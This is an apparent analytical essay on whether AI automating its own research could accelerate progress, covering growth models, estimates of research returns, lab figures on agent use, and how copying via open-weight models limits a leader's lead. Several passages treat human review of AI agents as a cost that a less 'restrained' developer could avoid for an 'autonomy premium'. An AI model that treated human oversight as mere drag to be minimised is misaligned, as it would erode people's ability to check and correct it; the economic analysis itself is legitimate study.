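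Suppose the level of a technology, A, starts at 1 and rises by A² each round. After the first four rounds it stands at 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. It grows faster than any exponential but is always finite. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity at the end of the first round. With rounds of fixed length, no rate of improvement can produce infinite technology in finite time. That would require the rounds to shrink quickly towards zero.

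Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a case in 1985. If AI did the work of doubling computer speeds and the first doubling took two years, AI running on the faster computers would finish the second in one year and the third in six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In practice, each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how much shorter they can make it.

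The long-run ratio between the rivals is therefore less extreme than in the last column of the table, but still very large if r is above one. Ord expects faster progress to widen the capability gap between a leader and a competitor a few months behind, because more progress happens in those months.

Human approval also slows research proportionally more when generation time is shorter, an effect the constant θ leaves out. If people need two weeks to review each new system, they lengthen a three-month round by about 15%. If the leader gets its rounds down to two weeks, the same review makes the rival's rounds twice as long. The autonomy premium therefore rises as research speeds up, even if the review stays the same. A restrained developer could avoid this only by speeding up its reviews or reviewing several rounds together.

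### Loops through revenue, chips and data

The number of chips soon grows, because better AI earns money that pays for more of them. Progress in one field of research also often helps another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these feedback loops together and show that loops too weak to sustain acceleration separately can sustain it together.

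Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chip design raises the pace of discovery in its own field by 0.6% and in the other field by 0.5%. On its own, each field's growth slows, because the pace of discovery must rise by 1% for each 1% improvement to keep growth steady. If both technologies improve by 1%, the pace of discovery in each field rises by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. With more fields, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all these responses is above one.

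Cunningham and colleagues apply this approach to AI development and get a condition with three terms:

r + y·(t + d) + (a·y/β)·(e + k) > 1

Each letter except r and β is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Revenue rises by y% when AI capabilities rise by 1%. Capabilities rise by t% with 1% more computing power for training, d% with 1% more data and a% with 1% better algorithms. Algorithms improve e% faster with 1% more computing power for experiments and k% faster with 1% more computing power to run AI researchers.

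| Term | How the loop runs |
|---|---|
| r | Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms |
| y·(t + d) | More capable AI earns revenue, which buys training computing and data, which make AI more capable |
| (a·y/β)·(e + k) | Revenue buys computing for experiments and AI researchers, which improve algorithms and so make AI more capable |

If the three terms are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.15, they add up to 1.05, and progress accelerates even though the research loop alone would die out. If human direction lowers r from 0.7 to 0.6 at a restrained rival, the sum is 0.95 and the rival's progress slows. The second loop can run without any improvement in algorithms, and if its term exceeded one, spending alone would accelerate progress.

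The condition assumes that investment in computing and data rises in proportion to revenue. For a whole economy, y is the response of GDP to better AI capabilities, which so far looks small, while for a single company it is the response of that company's budget. A company can buy more chips without moving their price much, so its loop can be strong long before AI visibly affects GDP. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, so y should include what investors add when capabilities improve.

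The loops also run at different speeds. A developer can use a better algorithm the same day, but revenue helps only after the developer has used it to build data centres. An acceleration that depends on the second and third terms would therefore take years to build up, giving rivals time to respond.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in a review of economic models. In almost every model, growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up that change but might not bring it about alone.

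The responses in the condition can change over time. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and his co-authors explain that weak links make extra AI workers less and less useful unless automation of new tasks advances fast enough. A sum above one therefore means progress is speeding up now, but the sum can fall below one later.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that ends this way a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of AI development more than others. It should help most where results are easy to check, as when an agent makes a model run faster and can measure the speed immediately. It should help less with designing new model architectures, where a developer may need a long and expensive test to find out whether an idea works.

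Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing to zero, the total falls by half, so efficiency only doubles. Until then, the loop can look self-sustaining, because better AI keeps finding ways to save computing, and the saved computing is used to build better AI. The loop stalls when the process AI cannot improve accounts for nearly all of the computing. A spurt can also end at a physical limit. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

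The restrained rival may eventually catch up. If its agents work on the same process more slowly, its costs will be higher than the leader's for a while, though at most double. Both developers' costs are falling toward the same floor, so the gap closes once the rival reaches it. The autonomy premium is then temporary even as a level effect, unless the leader used its time ahead to gain customers or start on the next problem.

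Training computing could impose a similar ceiling on all algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms worked much better on large models than on small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with

C = min(A, T)·T

where C is capability and T is training computing. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With fixed training computing, capability then stops at T², however fast automated researchers discover new algorithms. Two rivals with the same chips would end up equally capable, and the one with more chips would lead. The evidence has another explanation, though. Developers may have looked for algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more computing every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they and their agents would look for other kinds of improvement.

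Competition might also slow research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that innovate by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields is riskier but more valuable when it works. AI makes such combinations easier, but it also helps competitors, so each discovery earns monopoly profits for a shorter time. Once AI automates more than a certain share of research tasks, firms can switch to safer, incremental work. Total knowledge may still grow faster because discoveries come more often, but in some simulations its growth rises at first and then falls.

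Some evidence supports the narrowing. A 2026 study by Hao and colleagues, which Bazzichi and colleagues cite, found that natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. Productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference is not a measure of AI's effect. The incentive problem would also matter less to a government laboratory, which does not depend on monopoly profits, or to a developer that uses its discoveries itself and keeps them secret.

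### Faster AI research without a faster economy

AI research could also accelerate for years while the rest of the economy grows at about the same rate as before. The research loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at running a factory or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output.

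Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if enough of each algorithmic improvement reaches them. Suppose every 1% improvement in algorithms raises the growth rate of algorithms by 0.1%, but also reduces the share of progress that passes through to broad capabilities by 0.2%. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls by about 0.1%. If this pattern continues, algorithms can improve ever faster while broad capabilities grow more and more slowly.

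The pass-through could shrink because practical work lacks the quick feedback that AI learns from in programming and mathematics. An agent can check thousands of proofs or programs in an hour, but a new drug or a change in hospital routine takes months to test. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they expect it to extend beyond AI research to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and software.

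To a firm, a narrow lead is worth what customers will pay for it. If the extra capability earns little revenue, y is low, and the loops that run through revenue add almost nothing to the leader's growth. A state could value the same lead more highly if it included better cyber capabilities. A narrow acceleration could also broaden suddenly. For example, agents trying to improve a benchmark score might discover how to make a model learn a new job from a few examples while it works, which would make the shortage of training data for practical tasks matter much less.

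## What measurements of AI-assisted research show so far

On a logarithmic chart of algorithmic efficiency, a one-time boost from AI agents would make the line jump or steepen for a while, and a growth effect would make it permanently steeper. In a self-sustaining acceleration, the line would keep getting steeper even if the developer's staff and chips stayed the same.

The condition about people and chips is hard to test because leading developers keep buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Extra chips allow more experiments, larger training runs and more copies of the agents, which all speed up research even if the software has not improved. If a developer's researchers run three times as many experiments on three times as many chips, the agents may have contributed nothing to the increase.

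A straight-line trend is also ambiguous. If agents make research 20% more productive every year while ideas become 20% harder to find, progress looks steady, but it would have slowed without the agents. An estimate of the loop therefore has to separate what each input contributed.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns to research, r, as the product of three numbers:

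r = (g_A / g_R) · u · c

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and g_R is the growth rate of research inputs. Those inputs are researchers, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. The number c is how many capability points a developer gains when its algorithms improve by a factor of 2.7, and u is the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point. The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

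Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so the first ratio is one. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute puts c at about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. One more point takes roughly 15% better algorithms, which leaves ideas about 15% harder to find, so research has to become about 15% more productive for the next point to arrive as quickly as the last one.

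No study measures u directly, so they estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI sped up engineering work. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is well below 15%.

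Multiplying the three numbers gives an r of about 0.56. If λ and β are both 1, a developer whose research is 20% more productive than its rival's would eventually have algorithms about 1.5 times as efficient as the rival's, and the lead would then stop growing. On these figures, autonomy in research still gives a one-time gain rather than lasting faster growth.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also describes engineers' work, which is only part of what research needs. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham's team believes each point is now worth more than before, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

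The result also depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table applies the same formula to several of these estimates, still assuming that research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research needed per point | r if the actual gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 |
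| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 |

The loop would already sustain itself at the tenfold estimate, which comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI and covers all stages of training. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Counting that increase properly would raise g_R and lower r.

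Research spending offers another way to estimate u. If developers divide their budgets efficiently, u equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the extent to which better models can replace additional copies of the same model. A 2023 estimate of that second number is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would sustain itself only if at least about half of research spending went to running AI researchers, and at 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. Developers do not publish the share, and the 2023 estimate predates autonomous agents.

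### A higher estimate

Tadepalli gets a more favourable result by calibrating the two conditions described earlier, on the efficiency of automated researchers and the share of tasks they can do. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Staff at leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year. For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates. The most relevant one tracks the price of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware, and implies a 3.2-fold improvement a year. The lowest, about 9% a year, counts only improvements that work equally well on small and large models. Pooling all four gives a 2.5-fold improvement a year and an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

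The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Judging by the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the estimated capability return is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

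Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded one and progress accelerated without limit. In another 37%, only the return on efficiency fell short of one. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the simulations only reflect how much the published estimates disagree. Nearly half the uncertainty about the outcome comes from the speed of efficiency progress. Progress accelerated without limit in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

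The smaller of the two returns, which decides the long-run pattern, had a median of 0.99 and an interval from 0.44 to 2.21. For the same two rivals, with λ and β again at 1, the bottom of that interval gives the leader a lasting technological lead of about 38%, while the top gives one that grows without limit. The other estimates of the efficiency return that Tadepalli collects are no more decisive, with central values ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

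The two papers nearly agree on how research turns into better algorithms. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 1.00 in one and 1.07 in the other. They disagree about how much a gain in efficiency then adds to research. Tadepalli considers the point when automated researchers do almost all the work, and assumes that doubling efficiency doubles their supply. Cunningham and colleagues consider the present, when people still do much of the work, and by their figures doubling efficiency raises research effort by only 48%.

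Both could be right, since a loop that is too weak today may strengthen as agents take over more tasks. The main reason for doubt is that experiments need computing power, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Doubling the number of automated researchers will not double research output if they have to wait for chips.

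### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives the most widely quoted number. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whether or not it produces anything useful, so the number measures input. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked.

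Other input measures have grown even faster. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports that the value of researchers' usage at list prices grew at a similar pace. According to OpenAI, the median researcher's usage rose from over $600 a day in August to $2,400 in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top of the range at $23,000 a day. These sums matter for the spending method above, but they would also rise if most of the agents' work were useless.

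The number of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August, measures activity. OpenAI notes that the increase coincided with greater use of agents, but that the company also had far more computing power. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), lists experiments and lines of code under "outputs". Researchers do produce both, but an experiment can yield no new knowledge, and in open-source software most of the extra code never led to extra releases.

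Task success is a closer measure of what the autonomy premium depends on. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
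| Monitoring training runs | | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | | 25% |

Suppose people have to do every failed task themselves but spend no time on the successful ones. For tasks of two to four hours, a success rate of 46% then reduces human work by a factor of at most 1.9, compared with 1.3 in March. At 90%, the factor would be ten. Each further improvement in the success rate therefore raises this factor by more as agents approach full reliability, just as it does when firms automate their last few tasks. For now, a developer that removed people from these tasks entirely would lose more than half of the results.

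Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and they probably choose harder ones as agents improve, so the success rates may understate the progress. The rates could also overstate it if researchers avoid giving agents the tasks they are most likely to fail. OpenAI's September analysis used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It also found that high-level planning made up very little of what agents did, so people were still choosing the direction of research.

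Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the internal data to challenge forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's own research tasks is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The gap may be partly because METR's tasks are tidier than everyday research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Naam also considers another possible explanation, that some of the tasks researchers assign are impossible.

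Tadepalli's result uses the horizon's growth rate, not its length, so a shorter horizon would not by itself weaken it. But Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. With Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged, the capability return would fall below one if the horizon took longer than about 15 months to double.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's data show that in the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, fell by 59% for Astra-class models and rose by 17% for others. The increase offset about 85% of the decline, so restricting the strongest model left few chips idle. It is unknown how much the restriction set back research, because researchers presumably switched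 to less valuable work.

### Anthropic's share of automated work, and a test of judgement

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time staff spent on it, and had its own models rate how automated each was.

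This is also a measure of input, because it shows who did the work, not how much the work achieved. But if Claude could do 26% of research tasks by itself and in unlimited quantity, Tadepalli's formula would cap total research capacity at about 2.2 times what the staff could do alone. The true gain should be smaller, since people still supervise and experiments still need chips. Even so, an increase from almost nothing to 26% in six months could speed up research noticeably while the increase lasts.

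Naam reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in November and concluded that the company's models were accelerating AI progress, but that Anthropic required METR to remove the most compelling evidence from the published version. Outsiders therefore cannot check how large the effect is or whether it is growing.

*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests whether AI can choose good experiments. Models designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research problems, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the results with the best attempt on each problem from 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts' best attempts, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

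*TasteVal* comes closer to the rate of discovery than the laboratories' figures do, because it measures how much researchers learn from a given amount of computing. It also bears on the main doubt about Tadepalli's estimate, because if experiments are the bottleneck, choosing them 2.3 times as well has much the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips to run them on. However, eight test problems cannot represent a developer's whole research programme, and a researcher who has worked on one system for years may choose experiments better than a recruited expert who is new to the problem.

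### Discoveries that outsiders can count

If AI is making research faster, discoveries should be arriving faster too. The clearest increase is in discoveries of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers break into a program. The table shows how many were disclosed for four widely used products or suppliers.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
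|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 8.3 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 2.5 times | 1% |

The credits don't reliably show AI's role. Some name only a company that specialises in AI security, and many people who use AI to find a flaw may not mention it. More searching and spending could also explain part of the increase. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* puts the number of security flaws recorded across all software above 100,000 by mid-November.

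Even this sharp increase may be temporary. Old programs contain a limited number of flaws, and a better tool can find in months what people would have found over many years. After that, the rate of discovery depends on how quickly programmers introduce new flaws and how quickly the tools improve. Discoveries of serious flaws have also increased less than discoveries of minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more recorded flaws than in the previous six months but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited, though exploitation often comes later.

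In mathematics, the evidence up to August suggested some acceleration. Mathematicians posted 743 preprints in combinatorics in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025, but a preprint can contain a minor result. The number of problems solved from established lists of open problems is a better measure. AI had helped to solve three of these in 2026, too few to establish a trend. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which AI found a counterexample in three or more dimensions.

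The results since then make an acceleration much harder to doubt. In the 26 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize problems, mathematicians solved one. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of half of another, showing that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* reports that a committee of outside experts accepted the proof. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Radar Digital reports that on December 2 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, found by a team of agents with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

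These results show that mathematical discovery has sped up, but they don't yet show that it will keep speeding up. AI may be solving a backlog of problems that suited it and only needed a capable enough solver, as with the old flaws in software. The next few years should show whether the rate of discovery falls between model releases or stays high as the remaining problems get harder.

Public records of algorithmic optimisation showed no clear acceleration up to August. These records matter most for the research loop because better algorithms feed back into AI. Stockfish, a leading chess program, has gained about 50 points a year on the standard rating scale since 2013, with no visible change in 2026. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became only 0.6% faster in its 2025 release, after gains of 9% to 13% in each of the previous three releases. In a public contest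 to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, which made up a small share of the total progress. AI also set a record in a similar contest for image recognition, reducing the time by about 23%, which was not unusual for that contest.

AI has since contributed to theoretical work on algorithms. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that researchers found simpler proofs within days. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and credited AI with the main ideas. These methods have better guaranteed running times on very large problems, but they may not make everyday programs faster.

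The laboratories may also be improving their algorithms faster than public records show. They have little reason to publish an improvement that gives them a lead, and public contests use only a tiny fraction of the computing that the laboratories do. OpenAI has said that one of its models helped raise the efficiency of generating text by more than 15%. But that too is a one-time gain, and outsiders would need several years of such figures, along with the amounts of computing and staff behind them, to tell whether the gains are coming faster.

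### What forecasters make of it

In a pilot survey from August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that effective computing, which combines chips with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave a median of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. The question was about the growth rate, but because effective computing includes chips, a surge in spending could triple that rate without AI speeding up its own development. Respondents also answered before agents were doing much of the laboratories' work.

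Later forecasts are more about automating research than speeding it up. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither milestone would guarantee a self-sustaining loop, because if r is below one, even fully automated research slows down when the number of chips stays fixed.

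In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a co-author of the growth model with $15,000 digital workers, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also from November, he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and the results in mathematics were a major reason he changed his estimate.

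Patel's inference is weaker for the parts of AI research that, unlike proofs, need long and expensive tests. Even if AI proposed ideas a hundred times as fast, research would still have to wait for the results. If the improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn measured continues, researchers will at least learn more from each test.

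## How copying and competition limit a lead

In the calculations for automated research, the two rivals kept their discoveries to themselves. In practice, discoveries spread through sales, copying, hiring, publication and theft, a process economists call diffusion. A rival that copies quickly can grow as fast as the leader even if its own research is slower. The leader's faster research then gives it a fixed lead, as a level effect would.

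### Why connected economies grow at the same rate

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, separated the best technology anyone knows, T, from the technology producers actually use, A. In their simpler model, producers use whatever was the best technology a fixed number of years ago, so they grow at the same rate as T and stay a constant ratio behind it. Nelson and Phelps found this unrealistic because producers should hurry more when they have more to gain. In their other model,

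dA/dt = Φ·(T − A)

where Φ is the speed of adoption. They expected Φ to rise with education, since better-educated American farmers had adopted new methods earlier. A producer far behind has a lot to copy and grows fast, and its growth slows as it catches up. If T grows at rate g, the gap (T − A)/A settles at g/Φ. With g at 2% a year and Φ at 10%, the best technology stays 20% ahead of the technology in use. If g doubles to 4%, the gap widens to 40% and stops there.

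Nelson and Phelps assumed that the stock of knowledge, T, grows at a constant rate whatever producers do, and that all of it is open to anyone able to use it. In *Barriers to Technology Adoption and Development* (1994), Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott also assumed that world knowledge grows steadily, but in their model firms must invest to adopt it. The investment needed falls as world knowledge moves further ahead of the firm, and rises with regulation or resistance from workers. A country with higher barriers is therefore permanently poorer but grows at the same long-run rate. A rule that people must approve each step an AI agent takes would work like one of these barriers.

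In Howitt's (2000) model, from *Endogenous Growth and Cross-Country Income Differences*, each innovation brings one of a country's products up to the best technology in the world, wherever that technology was developed. If a country updates a fraction v of its products each year and the frontier grows at rate g, its average technology settles at v/(g + v) of the frontier. With Howitt's figures for the United States (v at 3.6% and g at 2%), average technology settles at 64% of the frontier. A country that innovates twice as fast reaches 78%, so its average technology stays 22% higher.

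In Howitt's model, a change that would raise an isolated country's growth rate raises only its income relative to other countries if it can draw on their discoveries. The change also raises world growth a little, so followers benefit too. Howitt cites evidence consistent with this, that income gaps among advanced countries did not widen after the Second World War. But a rival that held back could not rely on copying alone. In the model, countries that do no research stop growing because they never update their products. Staying at a given distance from the frontier also takes more spending every year, since each innovation gets more expensive as technology advances.

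### An equation for the lead

The following equation is only an illustration, but it shows how fast copying has to be. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's technology divided by the follower's. Δ is the growth advantage the leader would have without copying, and κ is the yearly rate at which followers close the gap:

dx/dt = Δ − κx

The lead stops growing at x = Δ/κ. If the leader's advantage is ten percentage points a year and κ is 0.5, x settles at 0.2, a lead of 22%. The table shows the leader's technology as a multiple of the follower's when both start level and the advantage stays at ten points.

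| Rate of catching up (κ) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 35 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no copying) | 1.65 | 2.7 | 33 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 1.56 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

Any copying at this proportional rate turns the growth effect into a bounded lead, but the bound can be high. At a κ of 0.05, the leader would eventually be seven times as advanced as the follower.

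A lead can also feed itself, for example when better agents find the next improvement sooner. If each unit of x adds ρ to the leader's growth advantage, the equation becomes

dx/dt = Δ + (ρ − κ)·x

If ρ is below κ, the lead still settles, but now at Δ/(κ − ρ). With κ at 0.5, a ρ of 0.4 raises the final lead from 22% to about 170%. If ρ exceeds κ, the lead grows without limit.

In the earlier example of self-sustaining acceleration, returns to research are 1.11 and the leader's research is 20% more productive, so ρ is about 0.12 times the rival's growth rate. When the rival grows 100% a year, ρ is 0.12, and a κ of 0.5 would hold the leader to about 1.7 times the rival's technology. But growth keeps speeding up in that example, and ρ exceeds κ once the rival's growth passes roughly 420% a year, so copying at a fixed speed would delay the runaway but not prevent it.

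### How far open-weight models trail

Some AI developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Comparing them with the closed models that leading companies sell is one way to measure diffusion. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If AI improves threefold a year, as in the earlier examples, a 93-day lead is an advantage of about 32%, and a 177-day lead is an advantage of about 70%.

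If followers stay a constant number of months behind a steadily improving frontier, the leader has a higher level of capability but not faster growth. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. These figures slightly understate how far behind the followers usually are, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 93 days behind a month after its release.

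Other measurements give longer lags on some skills. The table combines Raschka's figure with results from *Open-weight models* (Epoch AI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (the British government's AI Security Institute, or AISI) and *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026).

| Ability | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, across many benchmarks | October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
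| General, across many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| General, across many benchmarks | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| Length of tasks completed alone | September 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |

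The general lag shows no clear trend. The hacking lag narrowed on AISI's tests, and Epoch AI's longer figure for October comes from a different set of tests. Even for a single model, the measured lag depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3's lag at 9.8 months, but on a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which was about seven months old.

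Errors of that size could hide a slowly widening gap. A follower that improves 10% more slowly than the frontier would fall only a little over two months further behind in the nearly two years between DeepSeek-R1 and Raschka's comparison, but a year further behind over ten years.

Open models could be slowly catching up with closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones within about eleven months. But a similar extrapolation has already failed. Dborin predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that open models would reach the frontier on a date when Raschka instead measured a 93-day lag.

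Public benchmarks may make followers look closer than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, and a model that has learned to answer the test's questions may not be equally good at research.

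Even so, the measured lags imply fast copying. A steady three-month lag means that κ is about 4 a year if followers would make no progress without the leaders, and about 2 if they could manage half the leaders' growth on their own. At a lag of eight to ten months, κ is 1.2 to 1.5 in the first case and 0.6 to 0.75 in the second. All these values are above the highest rate in the table of leads.

The restrained rival can download these models, which keeps its technology within months of the frontier even if its own research is slow. It would still forgo the autonomy premium while the restraint lasts. The models' developers are a poor example of such a rival because, as far as anyone can tell, they are not holding back on autonomy.

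As Ord expected, the same lead in time gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. The advantage from a three-month lead grows from 32% to 78% if models improve tenfold a year, and to a factor of 3.2 if they improve a hundredfold.

### What could slow copying

Raschka notes that companies may have reached each score earlier with private models. If the leaders use their best models internally for six months before release, a public lag of three months is really a lag of nine months. With threefold annual improvement, that increases the lead from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 2.3. Competitors also cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot access.

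In April 2026, Anthropic released an early version of Mythos only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, according to CFR's *AI’s Economic Winners*. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that freely available models had come too close for such restrictions to achieve much. But the US government's CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

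A developer that withholds a model gives up the revenue from selling it. Sales pay for chips, which raises ρ, but they also give competitors something to copy, which raises κ. A state, or a developer with other sources of money, could afford to withhold more.

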